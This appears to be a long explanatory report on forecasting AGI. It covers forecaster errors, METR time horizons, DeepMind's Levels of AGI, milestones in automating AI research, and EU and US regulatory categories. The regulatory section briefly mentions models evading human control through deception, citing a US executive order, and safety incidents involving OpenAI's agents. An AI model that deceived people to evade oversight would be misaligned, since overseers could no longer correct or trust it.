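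The panel gave a 60% chance by 2040 but no median year. The table's figure of about eleven years is the time needed to reach a 50% chance, assuming the chance is the same every year.

Forecasters were wrong by a factor of about four on two benchmarks that involved no judgement about general intelligence, and by about the same factor on the Putnam contest and publishable theorems. The research forecasts missed by many more years, but mostly because the forecast dates were further away. The factor was clearly larger only for the Millennium problems.

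People did treat those problems as a sign of something close to general AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved them. Todd similarly explains that his own forecast missed because he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

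The comparison has a selection problem. A forecast for 2059 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so the table leaves out every distant forecast that may yet prove right or too early. It also includes only forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress. AI Digest's participants predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, and a table of their forecasts would look quite different.

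### Rival explanations

There is only weak evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress because they did not expect companies to spend so much on computing. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computation. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, yet scores had kept rising quickly.

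The MATH result also had several causes. Google trained a very large language model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its reasoning, and chose the most common of its many answers. Researchers surveyed in 2023 likewise thought progress over the previous decade had several causes. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower it would have been with half as much of each input, their answers implied that cheaper computing mattered most, but that data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort all mattered a good deal.

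Todd thinks he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both rises roughly double the odds of solving a problem, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40% during 2025, so the odds doubled about five times, from 1/49 to 2/3. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Assuming the score would keep rising by 38 points a year would have predicted about 69%, while assuming the odds would keep doubling at the same rate would have predicted about 90%.

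The 2022 tournament offers some support, since a simple rule that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters. But that comparison covered 38 questions on many subjects, and the rule benefited from slow-moving topics unrelated to AI. Extending a trend also couldn't have helped the MATH forecasters, who had hardly any earlier scores to extend. They would have done better to allow for a much wider range of results.

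Experts who remember failed predictions may be cautious, preferring to predict advances too late rather than too early. Superforecasters may also carry over a habit that works in politics, where most dramatic events don't happen in a given year. This fits their low probabilities for the AI results, but the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of caution would have made them underestimate progress in both fields, though they may still have been cautious about AI in particular.

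In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to matter but far enough away that few people will check. Sarma and his colleagues at RAND discuss the finding in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and ask whether recent forecasts have broken the pattern.

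Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, wrongly, that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out that they had mistaken a column in their spreadsheet recording how people reached their predictions for one showing who was an expert, and they accepted the correction. The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it comes from public statements, and people who expect AI in two hundred years seldom make public predictions.

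The large surveys do not show this habit either. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" moves the date one year later every year. AI Impacts' respondents moved the date for HLMI earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The habit also has no bearing on benchmark forecasts, in which forecasters predicted a score for a given year.

Of the four explanations, misread trends have the best support, especially for 2025 and 2026, when there were enough earlier scores to extrapolate from. They also explain why Steinhardt's forecasts improved so much in a single year, since he had new data and no definitions had changed.

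### How much the distinction can explain

The distinction probably explains very little of the error in forecasts for single benchmarks, because a forecaster can predict a score on MATH without a view on general AI. It may explain why respondents in 2016 expected AI to reach game milestones too early and language milestones too late. But they predicted the overall pace of the 32 milestones up to 2023 almost correctly, so there was almost no overall error for the distinction to explain.

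The distinction is most plausibly to blame for the errors in forecasts about the Millennium problems. The benchmark forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 4, and whatever caused that error presumably affected the Millennium forecasts too. Dividing by 4 reduces the panel's error from a factor of 9 to about 2, and AI Impacts' from 17 to about 4. On a scale where equal ratios count as equal errors, that leaves between a third and a half of the miss for causes specific to problems that seemed to need insight. The distinction is one of those causes, along with the form of the question and the length of the forecast, since people may be worse at questions that span decades.

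So a third to a half is an upper limit, and it applies to one event in one subject. Nobody can yet calculate a similar share for forecasts of general AI, because experts do not agree that it has been achieved.

### An experiment that would isolate it

AI Impacts already varies the form of its questions at random, but testing the effect of the distinction would require describing the same task as narrow to some forecasters and general to others. Researchers could choose a dozen tasks that AI cannot yet do, write rules for judging success, and ask when AI will do each one. One group of forecasters would see only the task and the rules. A second group would first read that the task is narrow and that a specialised system could learn it. A third would first read that many experts think the task requires general intelligence. All three groups would answer in the same format, with the tasks in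 the same order.

If the distinction has no effect, the three groups should give the same dates on average; otherwise, the third group's dates should be later. If the researchers chose tasks likely to be settled within two or three years, they could then see which group came closest.

The design could also test the strongest rival explanation, that forecasters misread trends. Half of each group would see past scores charted as odds, so that steady progress appears as a straight line. If the chart improved forecasts much more than removing the label did, misreading trends would be the more important cause of error.

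The number of people needed depends on how widely answers vary. Suppose that the natural logarithm of the forecast wait has a standard deviation of 1, so that answers a factor of 2.7 above or below the typical one are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 / (ln r)²

people, where r is the factor by which the label changes the wait. If the label doubled the wait, 33 people in each group would be enough. If it lengthened the wait by a quarter, the researchers would need about 320. AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached enough people for either version.

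Such an experiment would measure the effect on people who have used language models for years, and that effect could easily be smaller than it was in 2016. The reasons forecasters wrote down at the time would help with the earlier period, and Murphy and colleagues have 1.7 million words of them from the expert panel. Researchers could mark every forecast whose author argued that a task needed real understanding or general intelligence, then check whether those forecasts missed by more than others on the same question.

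## What do forecasters measure now instead of a single threshold?

Besides predicting when general AI will arrive, many forecasters now predict how far AI will have moved along a scale, or when it will reach more precisely defined milestones. The most important alternatives to a single threshold are Google DeepMind's grid of levels, the time horizon, the occupational definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and a series of milestones in the automation of AI research. Each keeps part of the old contrast between narrow and general AI.

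### A grid of levels

Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in November 2023. Legg had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. *Levels of AGI* grades AI systems by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill, and it grades narrow and general systems separately. It defines a general system as one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

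| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
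| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of adults who have the skill. Narrow and general AI remain as the two columns, but a system's level no longer depends on its breadth, so ChatGPT could be both general and weak. Morris and her colleagues thought that Competent AGI was closest to what earlier writers meant by AGI. They also listed the best language models as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, so one model could appear in both columns at different levels.

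"Levels of AGI" does not specify how many tasks a general system must do at a given level. Suppose a model performs at the 95th percentile on 60% of cognitive tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. It is Expert AGI if a system must reach a level on more than half the tasks, but only Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if it must do so on nine tenths of them. GPT-6 Astra is hard to classify for the same reason, because it is far better at mathematics than at automating business processes. A forecast of "Competent AGI by 2028" therefore needs a list of tasks and the share of them a system must do at that level, neither of which the grid supplies.

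Morris and her colleagues graded autonomy on a separate scale, from "tool" to "agent". A highly capable system may still work only as an adviser because its users want to approve every step.

Other researchers extended the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), adding a category between the columns for models that outperform experts in at least one field while keeping their broad abilities. Leading models have since developed in roughly this way, with mathematics and programming ahead of their other abilities. Google researchers returned to the missing list of tasks in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should be able to match. Like the ten scores by Hendrycks and colleagues, the taxonomy divides "general" ability into several abilities that researchers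 can measure separately.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures AI ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper by its researchers, uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics chip takes about eight hours. Software scores every task.

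Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, were timed doing most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

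Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. How long the AI took did not matter, only whether it succeeded. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

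The left-hand side is the odds of success. The fitting program chooses the values of h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β),

the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That note also describes a mistake in the fitting, which METR corrected in March 2026. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow and had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

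Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, which is typical of the models in the 2025 paper. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

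虎嗅网 gave figures for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which differ by a factor of ten. That implies a β of about 0.6 and a much flatter curve, so task length predicts success less well, because the model fails at some short tasks and finishes some very long ones. The gap between the two horizons is a rough measure of jaggedness within software work.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The success rate then halves with each additional h minutes, where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a third of h. The measured gaps between the two horizons are wider, probably because tasks of the same length vary a good deal in difficulty for AI.

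A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, and it may need far less time than that to finish one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, therefore warns against the common reading of a horizon as the time an agent can be left to work.

### The doubling time and the newest value

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days (seven months), and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

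METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and reported faster growth, with time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the faster growth came from the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026, adding tasks much longer than any in the earlier sets. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The earlier figure of 12 hours was also for GPT-6 Astra, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks and the way METR estimates their difficulty.

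If a horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives these dates:

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | end of 2029 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend and expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower column now gives a date before that range. These dates assume that the trend holds, which the method does not guarantee.

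### What the horizon leaves out

The main limit is that the tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check, the kind of work on which models improve fastest. The November update added work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

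A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed on the tasks. On a small set of METR's internal programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The same model would have a horizon of hours if measured against the contractors, but minutes if measured against the maintainers. Few people have been willing or able to do the longest tasks. In its January 2026 set, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

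These problems affect single horizons more than the trend. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

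But a doubling doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the next tenfold step, to five hours, requires much more improvement. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length, including at lengths where METR has few tasks or none.

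The tasks also become too easy for new models. In January 2026, less than a year after its first task set appeared, METR wrote that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Anyone fitting a trend to results on those tasks has to leave out the strongest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of omitting every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

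The horizon may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One method, which extends METR's trend using Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, gave the best model as of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

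Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The 70 minutes that 虎嗅网 reported for GPT-6 Astra is only about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The remaining gap fits Kwa and colleagues' 2025 finding that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, although they improved on those just as quickly. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

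In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Every desk job, at the 90th percentile

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still forecasts a single event that it calls AGI, but defines it in detail. For the panel's April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so if a lawyer's hour costs $100, the AI may cost up to $500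 for the same work.

This wording settles several points that earlier surveys left open. The definition excludes physical occupations, so plumbing and nursing no longer determine the date. A system can fail at a tenth of a job's tasks and still meet the definition. The fixed year matters because professionals who use AI will get better at their jobs, and a standard that rose with them might never be met. The cost limit is much looser than in the AI Impacts surveys, which required machines to be cheaper than people.

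Other parts of the definition are stricter. The 90th percentile is well above Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", and the AI must reach it in *every* occupation of this kind, so the date depends on the hardest desk job. Even careful writers find it hard to keep a definition of AGI fixed. A footnote in the Institute's own summary sets a different and higher bar, describing the event as outperforming the top human performer on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

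The panelists estimate the chance that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, a condition newspapers would probably leave out. The median expert puts the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%. Interpolating linearly between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is only a rough guide, because it combines the medians of different people's answers.

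The same survey asked about time horizons. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before they expected AGI. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. At a doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in about ten months. The experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not extend it, which would fit their record of underestimating benchmark results.

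### Milestones in automating AI research

Some forecasters track one occupation, AI research, because AI that can do it could speed up everything else. The first milestone in the scenario *AI 2027* is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The next milestones are AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, then AI far better than any researcher, and finally superintelligence. The scenario places all four in 2027.

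The AI Futures Project has since defined its milestones by what a company would choose to give up. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. These definitions cover the whole job, including the judgement that tests leave out, without listing its tasks. But no company will ever face exactly these choices, so outsiders have to guess what it would do.

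The forecasters first used METR's time horizon to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

If growth is steady, the change in the doubling time matters more than the change in the requirement. Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. The record at the time was 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, so about ten doublings remained. Making each of them 1.5 months shorter saves about sixteen months.

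By August the forecasters were dissatisfied with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the part of the uplift above 1 doubles and extrapolate from there, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5 with successive doublings. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people often misjudge.

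METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at the company, based on extensive access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

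Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have METR's conclusion but only part of the reasoning behind it. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts sharply because of METR's conclusion. In August, the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

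Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Unlike "AGI", such a threshold refers to a rate the company can calculate, although the result depends on which scale it uses to measure progress.

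The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic's research has sped up, but argues that this is evidence only about AI research. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may need data from other fields to become superhuman at nearly everything, and that data has to be collected at the speed of those fields. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain part of the acceleration.

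Forecasters still use the distinction between narrow and general AI, but under new names. An AI that could only do AI research would be narrow by the old definition, while the AI Futures Project's most advanced milestones describe a general system. The disagreement is about how long it would take to get from one to the other, much as Goertzel and his critics disagreed in 2007 about whether chess programs were a step toward general AI. AI research is a far more plausible step than chess because it produces better AI. But METR's assessment measured how fast research is going, and it contains no direct evidence about how long AI would take after that to acquire the other skills used in the economy.

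### The OECD's indicators and Minimal AGI

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth matches full human ability. The OECD's experts placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. An overall score would hide weak areas, and the OECD does not give one.

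Shane Legg has divided AGI into stages. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, and gave it a 50% chance by 2028, a year he had already named on his blog in 2011. He said "full AGI" would come some years later and cover everything human minds have achieved, including the work of great scientists and composers. Minimal AGI corresponds roughly to Competent AGI in the grid he helped write, and neither definition specifies how many failures at ordinary tasks a system may have.

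### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it measures | Can people settle a forecast? | Does unevenness show? | How soon does it saturate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance against skilled adults, for narrow and general systems | Only with an agreed list of tasks and a pass mark | Partly: one model can hold different levels for different tasks | Not until AI beats everyone at nearly everything |
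| Time horizon | Length of software task completed at 50% or 80% success | Yes, by calculation, while METR keeps testing | Partly: in the gap between the two horizons, but only within the tasks tested | Each set of tasks lasts about a year |
| The Panel's AGI definition | Whether one system outperforms strong professionals in every desk job | Yes, by a majority vote of the panel | No: nothing registers until the hardest job is done | Never, because it is a single event |
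| AI research milestones | How much of AI research AI can do, and how far it speeds it up | Hardly: the evidence is inside companies and the test is hypothetical | No: one occupation stands for the rest | Once AI does all the research, possibly in 2027 |
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities, each on five levels | By expert judgement | Yes: nine separate ratings | When AI matches people, scale by scale |
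| Minimal AGI | Whether an agent can do what people can typically do | No written test exists | No | Never, because it is a single event |

Forecasts of AI's time horizon are the easiest to resolve, but they cover the narrowest range of work. A question about all desk work has to be resolved by a vote because nobody will test AI in every occupation. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends following several imperfect signals rather than looking for a definitive one. It finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and it suggests events that should make governments revise any plan that assumes general AI is far off, such as AI doing more than half of AI research or completing software projects of several weeks by itself. On METR's newest figures, the time horizon that GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026, measured at 50% success,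 is one doubling short of two weeks. At the current pace, AI would reach two weeks around the end of the year.

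## Which categories do regulators and company safety frameworks use now?

Regulators and AI companies now classify AI by how many kinds of task a model can attempt, how much computation went into training it, and which dangerous things it can do. None of these categories requires deciding that a model is general AI. European lawmakers first drafted rules for systems with known uses, then added rules for the models themselves when large language models reached the public during their negotiations.

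### Europe's move from uses to models

In 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI law that sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended uses, with separate rules for unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples from the current law. Social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character, is illegal. Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants is high-risk, and its makers will have to meet strict requirements. Most other AI has few rules or none.

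This scheme suits narrow systems such as a CV-sorting program, which has one use that its maker knows. The developer of a large language model cannot know how it will be used, because one customer may have it sort CVs and another may have it write birthday poems. If the law regulated only uses, the customer sorting CVs would have duties, while the developer, who is best placed to change how the model behaves, might have none.

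The Parliament and the national governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the AI Act before it appeared in July 2024, and kept the categories based on use. If a company builds a hiring tool on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI already has duties for the model, and the company will have duties for the tool once the high-risk rules apply.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely in the *International AI Safety Report*, for any model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Neither definition includes a comparison with people or the ability to learn a new job. Older definitions of general AI combined breadth, level of performance and learning. Both newer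 definitions keep breadth, and the Act's also sets a modest performance requirement with the word "competently".

### How the Commission decides that a model is general

The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission concluded that it could not write a precise list, and chose a measure that companies can check themselves. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video.

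The number of operations reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. For the usual design of language model, a rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and would meet the criterion. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because the models just below 10²³ were mostly research projects by universities and non-profits.

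The type of output matters, in the Commission's view, because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues that language made AI general.

The Commission treats the criterion as a guide and gives examples of models that meet it but are not general-purpose. Each model in the table took 10²⁴ operations to train.

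| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Only transcribes speech | Yes, because it produces text | No |
| Only composes songs with lyrics | Yes, because it produces speech | No |
| Only plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Only models the weather | No | No |

The old distinction between narrow and general AI survives in European law as the boundary of the rules for general-purpose AI models. In most cases, a company can tell which side a model is on by calculating how much computation was used to train it. However, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a chess-only successor to Deep Blue would not count however much computation it used.

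### The class with systemic risk

The EU AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

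A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. It may learn this before training starts, because companies reserve the computers well in advance. The developer may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example by citing benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission assesses the danger without them.

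The Commission says that the standard will rise as the best models improve. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models, but forecasters cannot use the class as a milestone because some model is always in it. *Levels of AGI* compares systems with skilled people, a much steadier standard.

### What applies in Europe in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now examine models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover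 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

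The Commission can already recall a language model, but the original rules about uses are further behind. Bans on eight practices took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, followed this month. In May 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028.

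### "Frontier" models in American law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that had learned from broad data, worked in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until officials wrote more detailed conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

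The states then wrote their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a *large* frontier developer and must publish a safety framework.

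New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

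| Category | Where | What puts a model or company in it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | EU | What people use it for |
| General-purpose AI model | EU | Wide range of tasks; normally above 10²³ operations |
| Model with systemic risk | EU | Matches the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Dual-use foundation model | US, until January 2025 | Breadth, size and ability at dangerous tasks; reports above 10²⁶ operations |
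| Frontier model | California | Breadth, and more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large frontier developer | California | A frontier model, and revenue above $500 million |

### Why regulators do not need to identify AGI

A regulator would struggle to prove in court that a model was AGI, because the company could choose a definition that its model didn't meet. An auditor can check computing operations and revenue, and breadth is easy to establish for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes.

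The duties don't depend on human-level ability either. A model that helps a novice make a weapon is dangerous whether or not it can also do a payroll clerk's job. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises governments to base safety measures on particular capabilities and labour policy on observed effects such as job losses, and to keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines. Governments don't need to predict when AGI will arrive to do any of this.

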